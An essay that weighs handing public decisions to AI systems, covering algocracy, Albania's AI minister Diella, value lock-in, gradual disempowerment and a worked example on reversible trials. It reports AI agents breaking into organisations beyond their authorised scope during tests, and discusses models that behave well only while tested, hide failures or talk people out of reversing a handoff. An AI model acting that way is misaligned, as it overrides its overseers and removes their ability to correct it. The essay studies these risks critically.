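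*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. It suggests instead that expertise may not justify power because the options available can depend on who is choosing. Suppose an AI system could build water schemes worth 50, 60 or 70 to a region, because farmers who had no say would refuse to cooperate with anything larger. An elected council could also build schemes worth 80 or 100. The region would then get 70 from the AI system's best choice, but 80 from the council's second-best. This argument can favour elders where people respect them enough to make sacrifices when they ask. It could also favour AI systems one day, if people came to trust them more than they trust politicians.

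### The threat of algocracy

Estlund was thinking of human experts. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied a similar argument to computers. Algocracy is his term for a situation in which algorithms structure public decisions in ways that limit people's chances to understand them or take part in them. If algorithms find better answers than people do, anyone who cares about results has a reason to defer to them, and may end up deferring on nearly everything.

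Danaher distinguishes hidden algorithms from opaque ones. A government hides an algorithm when it refuses to publish it, and a court or a new law can force it to. An algorithm is opaque if people can't follow how it works even after they have seen it. Danaher considers opacity at least as serious a problem, and he is pessimistic about the two responses he discusses. Resisting the use of such systems would mean giving up some good decisions. Accommodating them, for instance by finding ways for people to keep up, might not restore enough understanding for people to take a real part.

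Old rulers hide a great deal. Elders often deliberate behind closed doors, and Woodrow Wilson's doctor kept the president's stroke secret. But their reasons are much less opaque than an AI system's, since anyone who has been proud, frightened or short of money can make some sense of why an old minister cancelled a dam. The difference is one of degree. People often misdescribe their own reasons, and the skilled nurses Kahneman and Klein discussed could not at first explain how they recognised an infection.

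The worry about participation applies much more strongly to AI systems. An 80-year-old can make only so many decisions in a day and must leave the rest to others, whereas one AI system could decide every planning application in a country. A ruler for life can also shut people out, as in Cameroon, where most of the population has never lived under another president. But people there understand his rule well enough, and are shut out because voters can't remove him.

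In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes algocracy illegitimate only when it leads to a failure to respect the public's rights or meet obligations owed to the public. This seems right. Few people can follow the calculations behind a weather forecast and nobody feels oppressed by them, but a woman who loses her pension needs to know why so that she can appeal.

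Volkov also argues that the usual standards of legitimacy may not apply to an algorithm, because it does not seem to have obligations in the way a human ruler does. In practice, though, a ministry would have to install the algorithm, and a ministry that owes people reasons for refusing a pension still owes them those reasons when it uses software to decide.

### Would handoff disenfranchise people?

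If AI systems made most high-stakes decisions, nearly everyone would lose whatever say they have in those decisions. Bentham's Bulldog takes this worry seriously but gives three replies.

One reply is that AI systems may have political claims of their own. If some future systems are conscious, they will have interests. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally. Excluding such minds from politics could disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Giving them the vote would hand them control by ordinary liberal means, since they would outvote everyone else.

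This reply depends on AI systems being conscious, which nobody yet knows how to establish. It also fits poorly with the main argument for handoff, which is that AI systems should decide because they are wise. A conscious system might deserve a vote because it has interests, whether or not it is wise.

Copying would be another problem, because if each copy of an AI system had a vote, power would belong to whoever owned the most computers. In a country with 10 million human voters, a company that could run 11 million copies of its model could win every referendum. Bentham's Bulldog favors regulating the creation of powerful AI systems, but the regulator would then decide the size of the electorate.

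The second reply is that humans could accept the bargain Bentham's Bulldog proposes, keeping control of matters near them and leaving distant parts of space to AI systems. Most people have no strong wishes about distant galaxies, so they would lose little they care about. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, because the bargain would preserve nearly all the political power people now have.

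But this arrangement preserves that power by giving up most of the case for handing decisions to AI systems in the coming decades. Pensions, dams and nuclear waste are all on Earth, so people would continue to decide about them, however much better AI systems had become at it. The arrangement also assumes that AI systems with control of nearly everything else would keep respecting the boundary.

The third reply is that taking part in decisions may be valuable only because it leads to better ones. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already elect representatives instead of voting on every law, that few object to denying children the vote, and that nobody expects a public ballot on which cancer treatments to develop.

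Children are a weak comparison for a permanent transfer of power, because they get the vote when they grow up. The cancer example shows that people are content to let experts choose the means. Patients can still refuse a treatment, though, and elected governments decide how much to spend on research.

The comparison with representatives is the best of the three, but it fails on the important question of dismissal. Voters can dismiss a representative simply because they want someone else, without proving that she did anything wrong. If people could remove an AI decider only by showing that it had made bad decisions, they would have to win an argument against a system that argues better than they do. The right to dismiss someone for no good reason protects people who are correct but can't prove it, even though it looks inefficient.

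Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, and says an early handoff should ideally include a legal process for humans to take power back, like a constitutional convention. That would make the comparison with representatives much stronger. The process would still be a weaker check than regular elections, which are held every few years whether or not anyone has campaigned to hold one.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks taking away one person's vote would be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent, and that handoff could do far more good than that per lost vote. Most people would probably agree about the war. But governments that suspend rights in an emergency have to show that the emergency exists and are supposed to restore the rights when it ends. In a handoff, people would lose their say first, and the benefits would arrive over millions of years if the forecast was right.

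The essay adds that if disenfranchising people is wrong, AI systems with good moral judgement would realise it and leave people more freedom. They might, but the same argument applies to any benevolent dictator.

### From the mandate to the loss

A right to decide is of little use to the public unless somebody answers for the decision. Suppose a government approves a large dam in 2026 and it fails in 2076. Either an elected 80-year-old president made the decision, or an AI system made it using a private company's model.

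| | Elected president aged 80 | AI decider |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the mandate | Voters and the constitution | Lawmakers, the ministry that instructs it and the company that trained it |
| Who can see the reasons | Parliament, courts and journalists, if the president answers them | Whoever has access to its records |
| Who can punish or remove | Voters, parliament and courts, during the president's lifetime | The ministry can stop using it, and the company can alter or withdraw it |
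| Who bears the loss | People downstream in 2076 | People downstream in 2076 |

An AI's mandate is harder to define than a minister's. A law might require it to protect a valley, and the ministry might also instruct it to keep costs low. The company's training would affect how it weighed these goals, and a new version could change that weighting simultaneously in every ministry that uses it, without a vote or an announcement. A minister can also change her mind overnight, but that would affect only her own ministry, and her colleagues might notice.

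An AI system could improve on how leaders now give reasons for their decisions. An old president may refuse interviews or forget why he signed something, while an AI system can keep a record of everything it read and wrote. But the record may not reveal what produced the decision, and the company behind the system may claim that parts of the record are commercial secrets. Lazar and Manuali, who want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions, think the models could help citizens find information and hold leaders to account. A resident who could never read 4,000 pages about a dam could ask her own AI adviser to look for weak points in them.

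Punishment works mostly through fear, and neither a leader of 50 nor one of 80 has much reason to fear what a court might do in 2076. A leader's party may still exist then, and it has some reason to avoid a scandal. For mistakes that come to light within about twenty years, however, the younger leader is easier to hold to account.

An AI system has no career to lose and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't suffer when someone switches it off, but its owner can suffer a loss. A company can also outlive a politician, so in principle it could pay damages in 2076 for a decision made in 2026. But by then it may have closed or sold the product, or its contract may have capped its liability. A court would also have to divide the blame between the company, the ministry that wrote the instructions and the official who chose the supplier, and each would have an incentive to blame the others. When a president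 makes the decision, people at least know who made it, even after he dies. The owner of an AI system could profit from it for years without most of the people living under its decisions knowing who the owner is.

One practical remedy is to collect the money early. Finnish nuclear companies pay into a state fund that covers the future costs of managing their waste, so the money will be there even if a company fails. A government could require similar payments from any company that supplied an AI decider. The fund would help the people downstream, but paying into it would not give the company a right to decide where the dam goes.

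### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government as a minister, to rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot helping people use the state's online services. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, and the agency reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

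An AI system has no relatives to favour, but the people who run it may, and it cannot guarantee fair contracts if corrupt people control its data and instructions. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, reasoned that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where entirely fair dealing is difficult. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind the AI minister Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Courts have yet to test these accusations, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

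The government presented Diella to parliament on 18 September 2025 as an avatar in traditional dress, and the session broke down in shouting within minutes. The broadcaster DW quotes the avatar as saying, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The judges described Diella as a tool for processing data on public contracts that has no legal personality and can't act independently. They found that the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers. More generally, they held that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and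 that responsibility always stays with the body or official that the law gave the power to. They also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data.

The court rejected the challenge without approving the appointment, though the government can easily make the ruling look like approval. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found it could not review decrees of this kind under the relevant provisions, and that the opposition members lacked the standing to bring a dispute between state powers. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

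On the court's reasoning, Diella is at most an AI adviser with a minister's title, and it may not do much advising yet. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that the system made decisions autonomously. After Diella's first year in the post, Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reported that it was still in development and that its role in tenders was unclear. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) includes an expert's view that a named person should answer for its decisions. Tirana Times reports that the presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a named person does answer for the system as a whole. But a company that loses a contract needs to know which official decided against it, and the title of minister could lead people to think no official did.

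The case of a human minister in the same government shows what removal and punishment can involve. Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Deputy Prime Minister Faces Corruption Charges* (2026) reports that a court suspended the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, in November 2025. Rama said he had refused her resignation three times before she left in a reshuffle, and parliament then refused to let prosecutors arrest her. In October 2026 prosecutors presented final charges, which include corruption in public contracts and money laundering. She has denied wrongdoing, and the case has not yet been tried. The process was slow and her political allies obstructed it, but the court could suspend her and prosecutors could charge her, whereas Diella has no legal office to lose and can't go to prison.

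Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, is suing the government for €1 million. According to Ta Nea, she agreed to appear as an assistant on the services website but says she never agreed to become a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed her case to continue. Her complaint is a small example of how a mandate can grow without the consent of the person who gave it.

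Rama still defends Diella. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). A good chatbot probably does help people fill in forms, but so far there is little sign that Diella has made the state more accountable.

### Board seats, candidates and agents

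Other organisations have given AI systems titles that suggest more power than they have. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, though the law did not recognise it as a director. In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system a non-voting observer on its board. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund went further that year, saying that the AI system on its board would have a vote.

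An AI system with one vote on a company's board would rarely decide the outcome, and the human directors would still owe duties to the company. But if the system voted for a reckless investment, the owners could not sue it as they could a human director. They would have to sue the directors who went along with it, or whoever configured it.

In Britain's 2024 general election, businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament as "AI Steve" and promised to be guided by a system that collected voters' opinions. He won 179 votes. Responsibility was clearer under his arrangement than under most, because Endacott himself would have held the seat and voters could have removed him at the next election.

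The Albanian court could call Diella a tool because it doesn't act independently. That description fits less well when AI agents go beyond their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. A report put the number of agents involved at nearly 700, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

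These cases are relevant to who sets the mandate, although none of the systems held public office and the companies were testing them partly to find such problems. Old leaders exceed their powers too, usually on purpose, and courts can then ask what they intended. The agents' owners had not wanted the break-ins, and the agents can't stand trial. The law should probably hold the owners responsible anyway, as it does in many places with owners of dangerous animals. Owners would then have a reason not to send out agents they can't control.

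### What the public thinks

Polls on AI in government give very different results depending on the question. In 2019 IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25% were in favour. In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. 51% of Europeans were in favour.

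These surveys don't establish that support doubled in two years. They covered different countries, and the second question combined more AI with fewer politicians, so some people may have supported it because they wanted fewer politicians. Opinion also varied widely between countries. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

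In the 2021 survey, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, but most of those over 55 did not. The gap could come from age itself or from differences between generations, and one survey can't show which. Young people may also know more about AI, or have a lower opinion of parliaments in which few members are their age. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, so most respondents had never used the kind of system they would now have in mind.

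In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge different ways of making EU policy. Participants considered the existing system the most democratic. They rated the process and outcomes of joint decision-making by politicians and an AI system about as highly as those of the existing system, but tended to see decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate.

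On the fairness account, a favourable poll would not give an AI system the right to decide, because respondents can say yes without bearing the consequences. A referendum could give it that right, within limits. However, a proposal as popular as the one in the 2021 survey could still lose a referendum because turnout differs by age.

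## Handing over control and being able to take it back

Voters who gave an AI system power in a referendum would also be deciding for people too young to vote. If those people later wanted the power back, they might have no way to get it. The problem is milder with human rulers, because their rule ends when they die, if not before.

### How one generation makes way for the next

Power changes hands most slowly when leaders keep it until they die. Elections can remove a leader every few years, and retirement opens up unelected posts, such as general or newspaper editor. Older people have some influence over what their successors do with power because they raised them, but that influence fades. Suppose everyone holds a belief, parents pass it on to 90% of their children, and nobody picks it up elsewhere. After ten generations, about 35% of people will hold it.

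Long tenure slows all of this down. On a court of nine judges who each serve 18 years on average, a seat falls vacant every two years. If medicine let them serve for 90 years, that would happen once a decade, and many presidents would leave office without appointing anyone. Term limits reduce this problem, since an American president can be elected only twice, however long people live. Much longer lives would therefore matter most for life appointments, dictatorships and family fortunes. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, is 93. If he could expect to live to 150, he might stay in power for another 57 years, and opponents now waiting for him to die would have much less reason to be patient.

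Longer lives would also weaken the complaint that old leaders won't live with the consequences of their decisions. An 80-year-old who expected to reach 150 could still be harmed by a badly built dam in 2076. Such a leader would have more reason to care about the future, but would be harder to replace.

Longer lives would slow changes in a society's values, but by how much depends on whether people keep the opinions they form when young. If most do, values change mainly as one generation replaces another, and doubling lifespans would roughly halve the pace of change. If people go on changing their minds, the effect would be smaller.

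### Hanson's comparison with descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, thinks that people who fear AI successors are mostly describing what happens to every generation. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that machines might surpass people at almost everything and unintentionally destroy what people value. Hanson (2012) replied in a comment that quoted the warning with the word "descendants" in place of the machines, and argued that the concern was much the same.

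Hanson's argument starts from three long trends: human power has grown, its growth has sped up, and values have changed faster when power grew faster. If lifespans don't shorten, each person sees more change in a lifetime. Older people then share the world with more powerful younger people whose values they dislike. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson expects technological and economic change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. He concludes that "our default future was never going to be aligned", with or without AI.

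In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls AI systems "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" anything that shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and thinks that most human genes in this sense are now cultural. He argues that developers are giving AI systems human traits and institutions, such as laughter, love, law and democracy, which those systems will pass on when they help build others. Hanson compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban emigration to space because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber people on Earth. He says it makes no evolutionary sense to favour one kind of descendant over another before any settlers exist.

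The evolutionary part of this argument is weak, because natural selection also favours having as many children as possible, and hardly anyone feels obliged to do that. According to a reply posted with Hanson's comment, one could also call a computer virus a "child" without having any reason to treat it like one. The argument therefore depends on whether AI systems resemble children in the ways that make people willing to leave the world to their children.

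In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI system reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson replies that this reasoning would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. He also doubts that people can influence AI systems only early on, because there might be a long period in which people respond to what the systems do and reward good behaviour. This hope is reasonable, but it requires people to keep the power to reward and correct AI systems.

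Bentham's Bulldog makes a related argument without claiming that AI systems are anyone's children. People already support handing the future to later generations, even though they expect to disagree with those generations, and would oppose any plan to freeze today's values. AI systems might gain control in the same gradual way, without anyone deciding to hand it over. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that keeping humans in charge would not preserve human values, because over long periods value drift (change in what a society cares about, whether or not anyone reasoned their way to it) will favour whichever values spread best. On this view, drift is no special objection to handing control to AI systems, since it will happen in any case.

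But people hand the world to their children largely because they can't keep it. A woman of 45 can plan to leave her house to a daughter she often argues with without agreeing to give it up now. Older people also mostly pass on power once they have finished with it, while a handoff to AI systems could take it from people who still had fifty years to live.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's position in an essay from his series on otherness and control. People worried about AI fear it more than they fear future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the extra fear is only prejudice against outsiders.

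Hanson expects AI systems to be fairly similar to people because developers will train them for jobs that humans used to do, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer the systems' values from their training. A company can train a system to keep honest accounts without giving it an accountant's reasons for honesty. Laws may not help much either. They restrain people partly through the threat of force, and if AI systems controlled most of that force, they might have little reason to respect a human's property.

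A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that AI systems may never unite against humans, just as clever people could gang up on everyone else but have too little in common to want to. Another reader replied that even if the systems didn't unite, people might fare just as badly unless the systems were aligned. History gives this reply some support, since rivalry between European empires did not protect most of the people they colonised.

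Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim about future humans more interesting. Suppose human values would drift until people alive today, even after careful reflection, would find the resulting world worthless. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to try harder to influence it, with or without AI. Hanson's comparison therefore gives little reassurance about AI, because a second danger doesn't make the first one smaller.

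Hanson's obvious response is that people today should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't control today's values. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Future beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad that they hadn't controlled today's values. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't give this answer if, as he says, reasoning had little to do with how values changed.

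Strict control is still unattractive. Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would stop unwanted value change by controlling everything that affects values, and he is wary of how much power they would need. Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort and would leave room for moral progress that people would approve of after reflection. Hanson has since become worried about drift among humans. According to the introduction to the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he thinks it threatens to end civilisation. The two now seem to disagree more about whether AI would make drift much worse than about whether drift can be bad.

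### A worse future or less freedom to choose it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes between "losing control of the future" in the sense that the future will be worse by present standards and in the sense that people will have less freedom to choose it. He doubts that any generation has had much of that freedom. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states and widespread slavery would follow. Competition and technology produced these changes, and values partly adapted to them afterwards.

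Garfinkel still thinks AI could lead to a much worse future than earlier upheavals did. Human biology pushes people towards certain values, and AI systems need not share those tendencies. He also suggests that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, that future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, and that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future deliberately. All of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent them.

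A commenter replied that humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it had never used that potential. This loss matters most in a handoff of control. Farmers in 5000 BC did not choose how the world would develop, but their descendants could still abolish slavery or change how they governed themselves.

Hanson is right, then, that predecessors never get a veto, and that a successor's values can horrify them. The comparison with children fails in other ways:

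- Children share their parents' biology and depend on other people for years. That doesn't guarantee kindness, but it limits how different they are likely to be.
- Newcomers arrive slowly. If people live to 80, little more than 1% of the population is new each year, so the others have time to teach them and to object. A company can replace every copy of a model in a day.
- The young also grow old. A generation that governs badly will lose power to its own children, whereas AI systems could stay in control indefinitely.

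For anyone deciding now, the most serious difference is that an AI system's control has no natural end. A bad successor is much worse if nobody can ever replace it than if people can replace it in thirty years.

### How AI could make values permanent

Dictators have often tried to make a country's values permanent, but they had to work through officials who had their own aims and eventually died. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove both obstacles. The result would be lock-in, where people can no longer change the values or institutions they live under.

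The argument has three parts. First, an institution could store its founders' aims without losing part of them with each human generation. A written constitution leaves gaps that later judges must fill, but a stored AI mind could judge new cases itself. Digital error correction and copies in many places would keep the mind intact for millions of years.

Second, AI systems could carry out those aims, if somebody had solved alignment. The systems might still drift as they learned new things, so the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original whenever a hard case came up and ask what it would do. It could also take a majority vote among several copies. If each of three copies independently had a 1% chance of drifting on some question, the chance that at least two would drift would be about 0.03%. Voting would not remove errors that all the copies shared, but the institution could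 avoid some of those by keeping its systems away from unsettling arguments or, in the extreme case, stopping philosophical inquiry altogether.

Third, the institution would have to defend itself. If it began with unchallenged military and economic power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else and stop them from creating a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could probably last for at least millions of years unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

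*AGI and Lock-in* claims that this would be feasible but does not say that anyone is likely to do it. The conditions are demanding, since most of the world's powers would have to either agree to set up the institution or lose to it. The same methods could also protect good things, such as democracy or a ban on certain weapons. But a constitution that nobody can amend will eventually be wrong about something, even if wise people wrote it.

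*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might become locked in without anyone planning it if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. Under those conditions, extending the lives of powerful people could mean that no later generation ever took over.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without a dictator or coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small, separate improvements in AI could be enough. People influence institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it. As AI systems take over this work, both kinds of influence could weaken.

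If a government raises 70% of its revenue from people's work, a general strike would quickly threaten most of its budget, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If companies run by AI systems later supply 95% of the revenue, the same strike threatens only 5%. Elections may go on as before, but the government has much less to lose by manipulating them or by ignoring what voters want in between. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, calls liberal democracy an "aberration" that arose because states needed free and educated citizens to compete.

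*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of the paper, adds that losing human influence in one area can cause losses in others. A company with fewer human workers may spend its profits on lobbying for rules that favour automation, and people who hear mostly AI-written arguments may come to find those rules sensible. According to the paper, people could eventually lose influence in a way that nobody could effectively reverse.

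The handover could start well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are faster and cheaper, they may take over much of the important work even if the assistants subtly distort the results. Nobody would have chosen the distorted values, and everyone on a team might believe they were in charge.

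*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that power could end up with a small number of executives, officials and owners, but finds little argument that they would also lose control unless AI systems were misaligned. A few dozen people who ran the leading companies and countries could presumably stop competing before they all lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress.

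Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's post about the paper, argues that losing relative power can be harmless. Aristocrats lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and in many countries they kept a vote and much of their land. The objection about the few dozen powerful people is stronger but not very comforting, because most people would have lost their say either way and would then have to hope that the few eventually died and left the power to someone better.

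The important question is whether people can take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. By this definition, people could be numerous and rich and keep all their formal rights, yet still be disempowered.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to reverse a handoff can be worth. Suppose a society has ten periods ahead of it, each perhaps a decade long. Human control yields a benefit of 60 per period, or 600 in total. An AI system has a 0.8 probability of turning out well, which would yield 90 per period, and a 0.2 probability of turning out badly, which would yield −100 per period. A bad system is bad in every period.

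A permanent handoff is worth

10 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × −100) = 520

so human control is better, even though the AI system would probably do a better job. Now suppose people try the system for one period, keep it if it works and take back control if it fails. The expected value is

0.8 × (10 × 90) + 0.2 × (−100 + 9 × 60) = 808

The system is the same in both cases, so the whole gain over a permanent handoff comes from being able to stop. If people ran the trial but always took control back after one period, however well it had gone, they would expect a total of 592, only 8 less than if they had never tried.

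The figure of 808 is correct only if people always notice a failure and can always reverse it. If they do both with probability *q*, and otherwise keep the bad system for all ten periods, the expected value is 520 + 288*q*. This beats human control only if *q* is above about 28%. A society that notices half of its failures, and can reverse half of those it notices, has a *q* of 25%, which is below that threshold.

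| Arrangement | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Human control throughout | 600 |
| Permanent handoff | 520 |
| Trial, with failure always noticed and reversed after one period | 808 |
| Trial, with half of failures noticed and half of those reversed | 592 |
| Trial, with failure always reversed, but only after eight periods | 584 |
| Trial of a bad system that behaves well for one period, with no later check | 558 |

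The last row is the most worrying because a bad system that behaved well until the trial ended would pass, giving people confidence without protecting them. If people kept watching and took control back after the first bad period, the expected total would be 814, slightly more than in the basic case because the bad system would also have produced one good period.

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a single bad period does limited damage. If a failure in the first period caused a loss of more than 1,140, even a perfect trial would be worse than human control. It is therefore sensible to test an AI system this way on bus timetables but reckless to do so on nuclear weapons.

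Noticing a failure may be harder than taking back control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking these losses over long periods. Failures are even harder to notice in many long-run decisions, because the harm can take years to appear. For example, a system that stopped maintaining dams might save money for two decades before one failed.

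Taking back control also requires people who can do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace staff with AI often deplete the human skills that keep complex systems governable. If people had lost so much skill that they produced only 30 a period after taking back control, the trial would still be worth 754. In this example, lost skill does moderate harm as long as people can still take over. The greater danger is that the same loss leaves nobody able to recognise a failure or willing to take over.

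Bentham's Bulldog thinks the worry about irreversibility applies to both sides, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. But people who keep control can usually hand it over later, whereas getting it back may require the AI system's cooperation. Still, in the example, each period of delay loses 30 if the system would have been good.

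### Six conditions for handoff

Under the essay's proposal, most decisions would pass to AI systems only if the systems were aligned, good at moral philosophy, open to changing their values, coherent, much more intelligent than people, and tested on lower-stakes work such as running a company. Before a full handoff, people would also spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

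Alignment comes first, and the essay suggests two kinds of evidence for it. Developers could check whether a system consistently behaves well in important situations where it could have misbehaved, or they could examine its internal workings for its motives. Good behaviour is weak evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested, as the last row of the table shows. Inspecting its internal workings would give much better evidence if the methods became reliable. Bentham's Bulldog also remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment "or be dead", but this doesn't help people decide whether to hand over power in 2040.

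Openness to change and coherence are both desirable, but it is hard to check for both at once. A coherent system should change its values only for good reasons, and examiners have to judge which reasons are good. Openness achieves nothing if they reject every change they dislike, but if they accept any change that comes with a convincing argument, a persuasive system could justify almost anything.

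*AGI and Lock-in* describes a method for preventing change that could also help here. Examiners could keep a copy of the system from before it changed its mind and ask that copy to assess the new view. If the copy strongly disagreed, that would be a good reason to delay acting on the new view, though it would not show that the view was wrong.

Openness also means that no test of alignment stays valid for long. If a system passes in 2040 and reasons its way to new values by 2060, the 2040 result no longer applies. The essay's condition of testing before handoff is therefore too weak, and testing would have to continue as long as the system held power.

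Running a company is a useful test of whether an AI system can handle money, staff and crises. But the system, like a human minister, would get little feedback on anything that takes fifty years. There is also no agreed way to test moral philosophy, so the second condition is the hardest to verify.

The intelligence condition makes it harder to take power back. The essay requires AI systems to show "immense cognitive superiority" before they make most decisions, because otherwise people could decide just as well themselves. But the greater that superiority, the more easily a system could hide a failure or talk people out of reversing the handoff.

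All six conditions concern the AI systems. The example suggests adding conditions for the people, who would need to be able to notice failures, run things themselves and use a lawful process for taking back control. The essay recommends such a process if the handoff comes early, but leaves this out of its main list.

There may also be no obvious time to check the conditions if the handoff happens gradually. Bentham's Bulldog expects that some clear decisions would remain, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. But by then judges might already have followed AI advice for twenty years, in which case a vote would only confirm a change that had already happened.

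Letting AI systems design their own successors would create a further problem. In a discussion of Hanson's 2025 essay, Vasco Grilo quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares present AI systems to dogs. Breeders made dogs friendly by choosing which ones could reproduce, and Boudry considers AI systems domesticated because people still choose which ones to build and release. That is a good reason to expect present systems to be fairly friendly, but it would no longer apply once a handoff included the power to build the next generation.

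### Trial periods, expiry dates and vetoes

Trials work best where failure shows early and does limited damage. A country could let an AI system run the water supply in one region while people ran it in the others. It could then compare the results, and some engineers would stay in practice. A useful trial would be much harder for a nuclear waste repository, because a leak might not appear for thousands of years.

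Somebody still has to end a trial that goes badly, and people who benefit from the system may resist. With an expiry date, the handover ends unless somebody acts to renew it. Suppose a law gives an AI system control of the water supply for ten years, after which control returns to the water board unless parliament votes to renew the arrangement. Supporters then have to make their case every ten years, and opponents don't have to prove that the system has failed.

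Expiry dates can turn into formalities. The US Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made fourteen permanent in 2006. Parliament would be even more likely to renew an AI system's powers if nobody at the water board remembered how to run the pumps. A stricter rule would require people to take over for a short time before each renewal. If the AI system were good, each full period of practice would lose 30 in the example, so these short drills would lose fairly little. Unlike a vote, they would also show whether people could still take over.

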